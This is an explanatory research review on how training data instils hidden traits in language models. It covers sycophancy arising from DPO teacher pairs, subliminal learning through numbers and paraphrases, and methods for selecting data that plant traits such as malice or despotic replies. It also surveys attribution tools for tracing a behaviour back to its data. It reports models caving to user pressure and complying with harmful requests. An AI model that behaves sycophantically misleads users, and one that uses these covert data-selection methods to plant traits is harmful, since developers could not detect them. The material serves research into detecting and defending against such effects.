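In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the obvious features were the wrong ones to check. They tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3 after each stage of its post-training by asking 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenging each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook contradicted it. The sycophancy rate is the share of challenges after which the model switched to a wrong answer.

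The rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning, rose to 32% after DPO, and stayed near that level through the final round of reinforcement learning.

The DPO stage used about 260,000 preference pairs. For nearly half of them, the developers used delta learning, in which a large model (Qwen3-32B) writes every chosen response and a very small one (Qwen3-0.6B) writes every rejected response. The model being trained is supposed to learn from the difference in quality. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing responses from those written by a pool of 23 models. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone made the model more sycophantic than training on the full dataset, while training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the increase.

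Blank and colleagues first looked for examples of the behaviour itself. An exact example would need more than one turn, and only 4% of the data consisted of such conversations. A keyword search and an automated rater narrowed these down to 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none was sycophantic. Typically, the user asked for facts that the model had left out, both responses supplied them, and the chosen response was better written or more complete.

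The data could also have rewarded agreement in general, the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe. To check, Blank and colleagues had a language model score every pair for agreement with the user's view. About 5.9% of the chosen responses agreed with the user, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

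In 9,895 pairs, one response agreed and the other disagreed. The agreeing response won 34.3% of these, about 31 standard errors below an even split. A developer who had thought to count agreement would have concluded, with high statistical confidence, that this data discourages sycophancy.

### What a student learns from two teachers

Blank and colleagues suspected that the difference between the two teachers (the models that wrote the responses) had caused the increase. Their reasoning starts from the way DPO explains a preference label. Call the chosen teacher *C* and the rejected teacher *R*, and let *p*_C(*y*) and *p*_R(*y*) be the probabilities with which they write a response *y*. If one of two responses came from each teacher, the odds that *y*₁ is the one from *C* are

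$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)}$$

In delta learning the response from *C* always wins, so these are also the odds that *y*₁ is the chosen response. Their logarithm is

$$\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two rewards. The reward that fits the labels best is therefore

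$$r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

A response gets a high reward for being more typical of *C* than of *R*, even if the difference has nothing to do with quality.

When a user challenges the model, Qwen3-32B gives in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. If a response can only give in or hold firm, the reward is about log(22.5) ≈ 3.1 for giving in and log(86.4/99.4) ≈ −0.14 for holding firm. The large model usually holds firm, but giving in still gets a much higher reward because the small model almost never does it.

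The argument has a gap because the derivation shows only which reward fits the prompts in the dataset, and the dataset contains hardly any challenges of this kind. Experiments are needed to determine whether the student generalizes the difference between its teachers to these challenges.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows some of the pairs. The student's sycophancy rate before DPO was 12.5%.

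| Chosen teacher and its rate | Rejected teacher and its rate | Ratio | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6% | 22.5 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | Qwen3-14B, 5.3% | 2.6 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | Qwen3-4B, 6.7% | 2.0 | 29.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B, 46.4% | OLMo-2-32B, 27.1% | 1.7 | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 26.3% | Llama-3.2-1B, 24.2% | 1.1 | 21.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B, 27.1% | OLMo-2-7B, 46.4% | 0.6 | 11.9% |
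| Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6% | Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | 0.04 | 0.6% |

OLMo-2-7B gives in nearly half the time, but as the chosen teacher it raised the student's rate much less than Qwen3-32B did when paired with the smallest Qwen model. This fits the idea that the ratio between the two teachers' rates matters more than the chosen teacher's own rate. Other rows fit less well, since the second and third pairs have similar ratios but very different results, and the Llama pair raised the student's rate although its two teachers were almost equally sycophantic.

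Larger models also tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a gap in general ability. The two OLMo 2 rows help separate these explanations because the smaller model in them is more sycophantic. As the ratio predicts, the student became more sycophantic when the smaller model was the chosen teacher and changed little when the larger one was, but the effect is modest.

The last row uses the same data as the first, with every label swapped. The student trained on it almost stopped giving in, but the swap also taught it to imitate a very weak model. Its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, and it often failed to give a readable answer within the allowed length. Part of the drop in sycophancy may therefore come from the model getting worse overall.

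Two further experiments support the explanation. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned the student on the chosen responses alone, sycophancy rose less than half as much as under DPO, whereas six other methods that contrast good responses with bad ones raised it at least as much as DPO did. They also kept the prompts from Tülu 3, whose original DPO stage had slightly reduced sycophancy, but had the two Qwen models write the responses. The rate rose from 11% to 27%, so the prompts alone cannot explain the increase.

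### Removing suspicious examples

If a few thousand pairs caused the sycophancy, deleting them should reduce it. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by comparing each one's effect on the model's internal activations with the change DPO had caused. Removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, deleting 30,000 pairs chosen by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

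Blank and colleagues also trained students on random samples of the delta-learning pairs.

| Pairs used | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 pairs are enough to produce the published model's level of bias, so a developer could delete most of the dataset at random and see no improvement. The failed filter left about 200,000 pairs in place, so it could have worked only if the deleted pairs had caused most of the bias. Its failure is good evidence against the bias coming from a small set of pairs that this method can recognise, but a better method might still find pairs that matter more than others.

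The study covers only one kind of sycophancy, two model families, and student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The increase also appeared only when the user's challenge was less specific. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, compared with 96.7% afterwards.

### Subliminal learning

The Qwen models' answers were ordinary text, so they may have differed in some relevant way that nobody measured. Experiments on subliminal learning make such a difference much less likely by using data with almost no meaning. Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the effect in 2025, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment.

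The researchers told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student picked the owl 48 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. Computer code and mathematical reasoning can carry traits in the same way. A teacher that gave broadly harmful answers also passed on that tendency through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

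Cloud and colleagues also helped to explain this by proving that one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the training data is about (as summarised in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, 2026).

A simplified version shows why. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights that both models share. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, take its inner product with δ:

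$$\delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J\,\delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether the student trains on number sequences or essays about owls. The proof requires the same *J* for both models, so they must start from the same weights. It covers only a single small step and doesn't determine how far the student moves or which of the teacher's traits will become visible.

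*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the effect is large in Qwen, smaller in Gemma and essentially absent in Ministral.

### Does the student need the same starting point?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes this to the almost arbitrary way a teacher turns its preference into numbers. Only a student with nearly the same internal structure can therefore link those numbers to the same preference.

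Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. They trained small student models on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how often a student favoured the animal more than every control did, and the typical gain in those cases.

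| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different Pythia models was often strongest after long training that also made the student worse at predicting text, so the effect in a normal pipeline may differ. Students are increasingly trained on the teacher's full set of next-word probabilities instead of on finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But the full set includes probabilities for animal names, and removing those from training sharply reduced the transfer.

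Tang and colleagues also identified part of the signal. They counted how often the biased teacher began a sequence with each number, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, these sequences retained 40–92% of the transfer. The signal there was largely a skew in the frequencies, which can't be seen in one sequence but would show up in a count across many. In OLMo models the artificial sequences retained only 5–36%, and in larger chat models earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect, so the order of the numbers must also matter.

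A signal spread across many examples can still be concentrated in small parts of them. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the transfer comes from a few places in the text, called divergence tokens, where a teacher with another trait would have continued differently. Ignoring those positions during training mostly removes the effect.

### When faithful paraphrases carry a preference

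Number sequences are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told the model GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a software update. Another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

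The student's preference for dolphins was 19 percentage points higher than that of a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without a favourite animal. The difference was 11 points for eagles, only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The student still came to prefer dolphins, by 18 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so repeated mention of dolphins does not explain the preference. A second automated check found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insults in fewer than 0.5% of the accepted paraphrases.

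Gisler and colleagues did not have people check the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. They also tested only one model and only animal preferences. Even so, someone reading the sentences about dolphins one at a time would probably expect them to have the opposite effect.

### The whole dataset can reveal the trait

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that a dataset can reveal a trait that isn't visible in individual examples. The paper proves that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no system prompt predicts a teacher model's responses better on average than the teacher's own prompt. In principle, a developer can therefore recover the hidden instruction by searching for the prompt that best predicts the data.

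Searching every possible text is impossible, so the researchers first adjusted a set of artificial word vectors until these predicted the data well. They then had the model put those vectors into words. For number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. When GPT-5.4-mini instead proposed prompts after looking at examples, using the prompts' scores as feedback, it named the right animal in none of 20 attempts.

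The search needs no list of candidates, which partly solves the problem of not knowing which feature to count. However, Hu and colleagues tested it only on datasets that they or others had built to contain a hidden effect, and some of the recovered prompts included invented details. The method also recovered animals from datasets that had barely changed the student trained on them, so finding a hidden signal in the data does not prove that a model will learn it.

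### Building a hidden signal from ordinary data

In the experiments so far, a biased teacher wrote the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, show that selecting existing examples can have the same effect. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with a system prompt *s* that describes some behaviour, such as loving elephants. It then scores each preference pair by how much that prompt increases a model's preference for the chosen response *r*⁺ over the rejected response *r*⁻:

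$$w = \log\frac{\Pr[r^+\mid p,s]}{\Pr[r^-\mid p,s]} - \log\frac{\Pr[r^+\mid p]}{\Pr[r^-\mid p]}$$

Here *p* is the user's prompt. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train a student on them without the system prompt.

The theory behind this assumes that a model's log-probabilities have a simple structure. Each system prompt corresponds to a vector φ(*s*), each prompt with its response corresponds to a vector ψ(*p*,*r*), and

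$$\log \Pr[r\mid p,s] \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\,\varphi(s)\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Adding the system prompt then amounts to moving in the direction *v* = φ(*s*) − φ(∅), where ∅ means no system prompt. The score *w* measures how far the difference between the chosen and rejected responses points in that direction. Most pairs have nothing to do with elephants but still point slightly towards or away from *v* by accident. If a developer keeps only those that point towards it, the small contributions add up, as the small skews in raters' votes did in the earlier arithmetic.

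The same theory explains subliminal learning. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, point out that a response written under a system prompt is usually more probable with that prompt than without it. The average difference in log-probability is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The number sequences from a teacher prompted to love owls therefore lean towards *v* even without selection. The explanation also assumes that fine-tuning mostly changes the model's default position φ(∅) and leaves the vectors ψ nearly fixed.

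The experiments described in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) used Tulu 2.5, a standard collection of preference data. The researchers kept the top tenth of the pairs and removed those directly related to the target. After training on a subset selected for elephants, a model asked about budgeting warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills. Other subsets made models answer like a despot, or reply in a foreign language even though every selected example was in English.

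These effects also appeared in models that had not been used to select the data, which usually doesn't happen with subliminal learning from numbers. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by using a small OLMo 2 model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for sycophancy or malice. Training on the selected pairs increased the chosen trait in that model and in four unrelated ones, compared with training on random subsets.

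Blank and colleagues tried the same method on Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs, but it had little effect. The 25,000 pairs that scored highest for giving in to pressure made students at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did. On Tulu 2.5 the method worked as expected. In ordinary preference data, some pairs apparently push students towards sycophancy and others away from it, so selection helps. When the same two teachers wrote every pair, nearly all of the pairs may push the same way, so it matters less which ones are selected.

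### Behaviours with concentrated causes

None of this shows that biases usually have diffuse sources. Apart from the Olmo 3 case, researchers built these datasets on purpose and used many of them to test a harmless preference for an animal. Some harmful behaviours clearly come from identifiable examples or rewards. OpenAI traced much of the goblin habit to one reward, and the filter that failed on sycophancy removed most of another behaviour.

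A surprising effect can also have a cause that is visible in the training data. Syla and Li describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Few people would have predicted this, but anyone who could recognise a security flaw would have seen that the training examples were bad.

A signal spread across many examples may still come from a single decision. The sycophancy in Olmo 3 had no identifiable source among the 260,000 pairs, but most of it apparently came from the choice of two teacher models. The dolphin preference came from one system prompt. Gisler and colleagues therefore suggest recording which model generated a dataset and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. For Olmo 3, this would have meant comparing how often the two models gave in when challenged.

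## Tracing a behaviour back to its training data

Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. If it works, a developer whose model has begun to comply with harmful requests can find the examples responsible, remove them and retrain.

The underlying question is how the model would behave if a particular example had been missing from the training set. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, define the true influence of example *i* on the model's output for a new input as

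$$\mathcal{I}_i = f(x_{\text{new}};\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(x_{\text{new}};\hat\theta)$$

where θ̂ stands for the weights after training on everything, and θ̂₋ᵢ for the weights after training on everything except example *i*. Computing this exactly takes one extra training run per example, or about 260,000 runs for the preference pairs of Olmo 3.

Removing examples one at a time can also mislead, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues point out in *Under the Influence* (2026). Two training runs on identical data differ by chance, and the effect of one example may be smaller than that difference. The method can also miss the effects of groups. If the model can learn the same thing from either of two examples, removing one may change nothing, although removing both would.

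Researchers estimate how much each example influences the behaviour, remove the few thousand with the highest scores, and retrain once. They compare the result with a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen examples, because removing any data changes a model somewhat. If removing the top-scoring examples affects the behaviour no more than random removal does, the researchers have not found a set of examples that causes it, however plausible those examples look.

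### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid retraining by considering a very small change. Suppose that training gives example *zᵢ* a little extra weight ε:

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}L(z_j,\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z_i,\theta)\right]$$

The influence of the example is the rate at which the behaviour changes as ε moves away from zero. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give it as

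$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_i)=\left.\frac{d f(\theta(\varepsilon))}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta)$$

The terms are as follows:

- *f*(θ) is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the average log-probability of a set of responses that show it.
- ∇*f* is the direction in which a change to the weights would increase the behaviour fastest.
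- ∇*L*(*zᵢ*) is the direction that would increase the loss on the example. Training moves the weights the opposite way, which explains the minus sign.
- *H*, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the example's effect where the data holds the weights firmly in place and enlarges it where the data hardly constrains them.

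A positive score means more weight on the example would strengthen the behaviour. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/*N*, so the predicted effect of removal is the score times −1/*N*.

A model that consists of one number, fitted to 100 measurements by least squares, is simple enough to check by hand. The best fit is the average of the measurements. If the average is 10 and one measurement is 30, that measurement has a score of 20, and the formula predicts that removing it will lower the average by 0.200. The average actually falls by 20/99, or about 0.202.

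The formula is much harder to apply to language models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train neural networks that far, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that the usual corrections for this make the formula measure something other than the effect of removal. The Hessian would also have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights, so researchers replace it with approximations such as K-FAC, which uses much smaller matrices for each layer, or its refinement EK-FAC.

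Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the approximations find relevant examples. They trained small GPT-2 models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. In the largest model, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". Many of the other top-ranked sentences offered indirect support, as "The boy hurt his knee" might for the reflexive. For facts linking two names, at most 35% of the top sentences contained both names. An influential example may therefore be relevant in a way the reader does not expect.

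Attribution also tends to get worse when the evidence is spread across many documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught the model Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When one document stated each fact, the approximation TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, TRAK's top 50 included fewer than 10% of them. On the same two measures, EK-FAC scored 70% and 45%.

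Part of the trouble came from the way these methods score a document. They average over all its tokens, although only a few may state the fact. They also use the gradient of the ordinary training loss, which shrinks as the model becomes sure of a token:

$$\nabla L_{\text{ordinary}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and the log-odds loss is −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. When *p* is 99%, the gradient of the ordinary loss is only a hundredth of the gradient of the log-odds loss, so the tokens the model has learned best hardly count. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. These changes help when the evidence is in a few tokens, but they may help much less when a bias is spread thinly over a whole response.

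Consistent with this, Tong and colleagues prove that TRAK can badly misorder training examples by influence but still separates very influential examples from weakly influential ones. Their main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most language models. If the result also holds for language models, TRAK would be useful for tracing a behaviour with a few strong causes and much less useful for one with 100,000 weak causes of similar size.

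### Cheaper methods

The simplest approximation leaves out the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss, and scores each example by how closely its gradient matches the behaviour's gradient. This method, called gradient similarity, was consistently the weakest of the three approximations that Sindlinger and colleagues compared.

To use an activation probe, the researcher finds a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes responses with the behaviour from responses without it, then scores each training example by how far its activations point in that direction. This method doesn't require gradients.

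Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show that probes are a rough version of influence functions. They begin by changing the behaviour *f* from the probability of a particular response to the strength of the concept *v* in the model's activations. This alone gives the method they call Concept Influence. If one then drops the Hessian and ignores differences in how the weights affect the activations for different inputs, the score is roughly proportional to

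$$v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

where *a*(*x*,*y*) is the activation for the training response and *a*(*x*,*y*′) is the activation for the response the model would have written itself. An example scores highly if it shows more of the concept than the model already does. Leaving out the second term makes the method faster still, but it then gives high scores to examples that resemble what the model would have written anyway. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, 142 with the formula above and 57 with the shorter version.

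Using a concept also avoids a weakness of influence functions, which tend to match the wording of the test response. In one case, a model's violent advice about revenge also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief, and Concept Influence to data about criminality and conspiracy theories. Kowal and colleagues also built four training sets that were half harmless and half harmful, removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. Concept Influence worked best on all four. The probes did well when the harmful data, such as bad medical advice, resembled the test questions, but the fastest probe sometimes failed completely when the harmful examples were wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

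The third option is to have a language model read each example and score how likely it is to encourage the behaviour. This requires no access to the trained model's weights, but the scoring model can use only what is visible in the text, and the neutral-looking data described earlier would give it little evidence.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Attribution has succeeded for at least one bias that nobody introduced deliberately. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a behaviour that OLMo 2 7B acquired during DPO. The model began to comply with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It refused the same requests without the instruction, both before and after DPO.

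Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. For each request, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer, then averaged the differences to get a probe. Adding the probe to the pre-DPO model's activations made that model comply too, but again only when the formatting instruction was present, so the probe had captured the specific habit.

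They then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matched the probe. In the top pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude or harmful request, often one with detailed instructions about tone and format, and the rejected response refused. The table shows the effect of changing the data and repeating DPO, measured on 120 other prompts.

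| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not hurt the model's results in mathematics or following instructions, but swapping the labels slightly lowered its mathematics score. A gradient method and a language-model judge did better than the probe when few pairs were removed, but the probe did best overall. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

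Removing the pairs gives better evidence of what caused the behaviour than swapping their labels. Swapping also removes the original training signal, but it adds thousands of pairs that teach the model to refuse, and these could reduce harmful answers whatever their original cause.

Luo and colleagues used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether four models would decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their responses reliably made the models decline more or less often, depending on the rewrite, and had a larger effect than rewriting random examples. Rewriting an example can therefore change a model's behaviour even if removing it would have little effect.

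The probe method's success with OLMo 2 also depended on the kind of behaviour. Thousands of preference pairs may have shown the unwanted habit openly. The same method failed on Olmo 3's sycophancy, and Blank and colleagues found no such pairs behind that behaviour.

### When filtering does no better than chance

Rosser and Lee tested attribution on a wider range of habits in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum. They started from Olmo 3 7B after its base training and fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the published data for the reasoning version. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They then chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

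- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal political answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with four methods: EK-FAC, a probe, a method based on how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations, and a language-model judge. They removed the top 10% and retrained, then did the same with the top 25% in a second test. Refusal was the only behaviour for which this clearly beat random removal. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks too, but that retrained model behaved like the original base model on everything else, so its fine-tuning had probably gone wrong.

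Some of the failures are hard to explain by a poor ranking of the training examples. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", yet after 10% of the data was removed, the model told users that their feelings were valid no less often. When Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, the share of answers with bold text also stayed the same.

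The methods did work on a problem with a known answer. Training on risky financial advice, like training on insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then used each method to remove half of the mixture.

| Method | Share of the financial examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
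|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the bad examples than the activation method did but reduced the harmful answers much less, so some bad examples probably mattered more than others. Removing examples at random cut the harmful answers by about a quarter, which is why a random baseline is necessary.

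However, this was a much easier problem than the main one. Half the examples were bad, a reader could recognise them, and each method was allowed to remove as many examples as there were bad ones. The result rules out a basic fault in the methods, but they could still miss rarer or less obvious causes.

### A diffuse influence or an existing persona

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the failures. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through weak traces in nearly all of the examples. Alternatively, the model may have already learned them from earlier data, as part of one or more assistant personas. Fine-tuning would then only make the model act as an assistant more consistently, which would also bring out the rest of the persona.

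If the second explanation is right, almost any assistant-style data should bring the behaviours out. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, and most of the behaviours appeared. Formatting and the validation of feelings were weaker than after ordinary fine-tuning, and refusal did not increase. When they added the examples the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned. Coding answers could still contain diffuse traces of the other behaviours, so this experiment alone doesn't settle the question.

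Looking for the behaviours before fine-tuning is more informative. The base model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the short fine-tuning, so part of the measured difference between the two came from how often each model behaved like a chatbot. Rosser and Lee corrected for this by starting the base model's reasoning with the word "Okay", and separately by counting only its usable answers. The gap then disappeared for several behaviours but remained for formatting, refusal and validating feelings, the same three that had been weaker after training on code.

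The model could have learned the persona in the stage just before fine-tuning, which already included instructions, reasoning and even an older version of the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated the experiment from a checkpoint before that stage. From there, the model needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the validation of feelings, and training on code alone reproduced the usual behaviours less fully. Both results favour the persona explanation, although the longer training makes the comparison harder to interpret.

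Each of the two explanations may be right about a different behaviour. The habit of presenting both sides seems to predate fine-tuning. The validation of feelings seems to have been learned during fine-tuning, but filtering could not remove it from the main model, as one would expect if the influence were spread across many training examples.

A more direct test would fine-tune the base model twice on the same coding problems, each time with answers from a different model, where the two models differ in the behaviour. If the behaviour after fine-tuning depends on which model wrote the answers, the answers must carry traces of it. If both fine-tuned models show it equally, the persona explanation is more likely. Rosser and Lee did not run this test, and their results come from one small model, a reduced training run and 100 test questions per behaviour.

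### Attribution in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from responses it writes during training, called rollouts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) notes that developers often publish only the prompts and rewards, so outsiders have no responses to examine. Even researchers with full access can easily mistake other signals for evidence of which examples caused a behaviour.

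Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this with the BehaviorTrace tools. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first through ten fine-tuning examples and then through reinforcement learning. Early in training, he gave a bonus reward to some of the rollouts that contained "QZXBT". The rewarded rollouts were already known to cause the behaviour, because in a closely matched set of earlier runs, removing them and retraining had reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random rollouts had no effect.

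Nautiyal then compared several gradient methods for finding the rewarded rollouts with a control that ranked training steps by gradient size and used no information about the behaviour. The table shows the share of the highest-ranked rollouts that were correct in three runs with different random seeds.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best targeted method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
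| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The second row makes the targeted methods look less impressive. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if they all receive the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward and so produced larger gradients. A large gradient shows that the model learned something at that step, but doesn't show what it learned.

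None of the methods could identify which rollouts within the early period had received the bonus. This was partly unavoidable because all the rollouts in a training step shared one gradient, so Nautiyal computed separate gradients for newly generated responses. The probability the model assigned to a response then predicted whether it contained "QZXBT" at least as well as any gradient method did. After he corrected for this, the targeted method ranked a response with the word above one without it 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, where 50% is chance. With fresh responses from the second model, the 62% fell to 53%. Looking at only one run could have led to the wrong conclusion.

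The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens themselves did line up with the behaviour in every run, but this signal was lost when averaged over a whole response, much as Yu and colleagues found with documents. The experiment used a very small model and a nonsense word, so attribution could work better or worse for natural habits in larger models. Developers can sometimes avoid gradients, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblin habit by comparing rewards.

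### Predicting a bias before training

Researchers can also examine preference data before training to predict what a model will learn from it. The model learns from the differences between chosen and rejected responses, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures separately how much sycophancy a dataset contains and how much more of it the chosen responses show than the rejected ones.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, make such comparisons for many concepts at once, without a list of suspected biases. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. After grouping related features, they calculate for each preference pair how much more the chosen response shows a concept *m* than the rejected one does. Call this difference *u*. For a group *k*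 of similar training pairs, they then compute

$$\Delta_{k,m}=\mathbb{E}_{i\in k}[u_{i,m}]-\mathbb{E}_{i\notin k}[u_{i,m}]$$

Subtracting the average for the rest of the data removes general tendencies, such as chosen responses being longer. A large positive value predicts that training will strengthen the concept in that context.

They tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3. One version of the method searches for the parts of the dataset that reward a given concept in the responses. Its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed during DPO (R² = 0.9). A second version searches for the responses that the labels favour for a given type of prompt. Its R² was only 0.58, partly because many of its groups contain only about 0.1% of the data.

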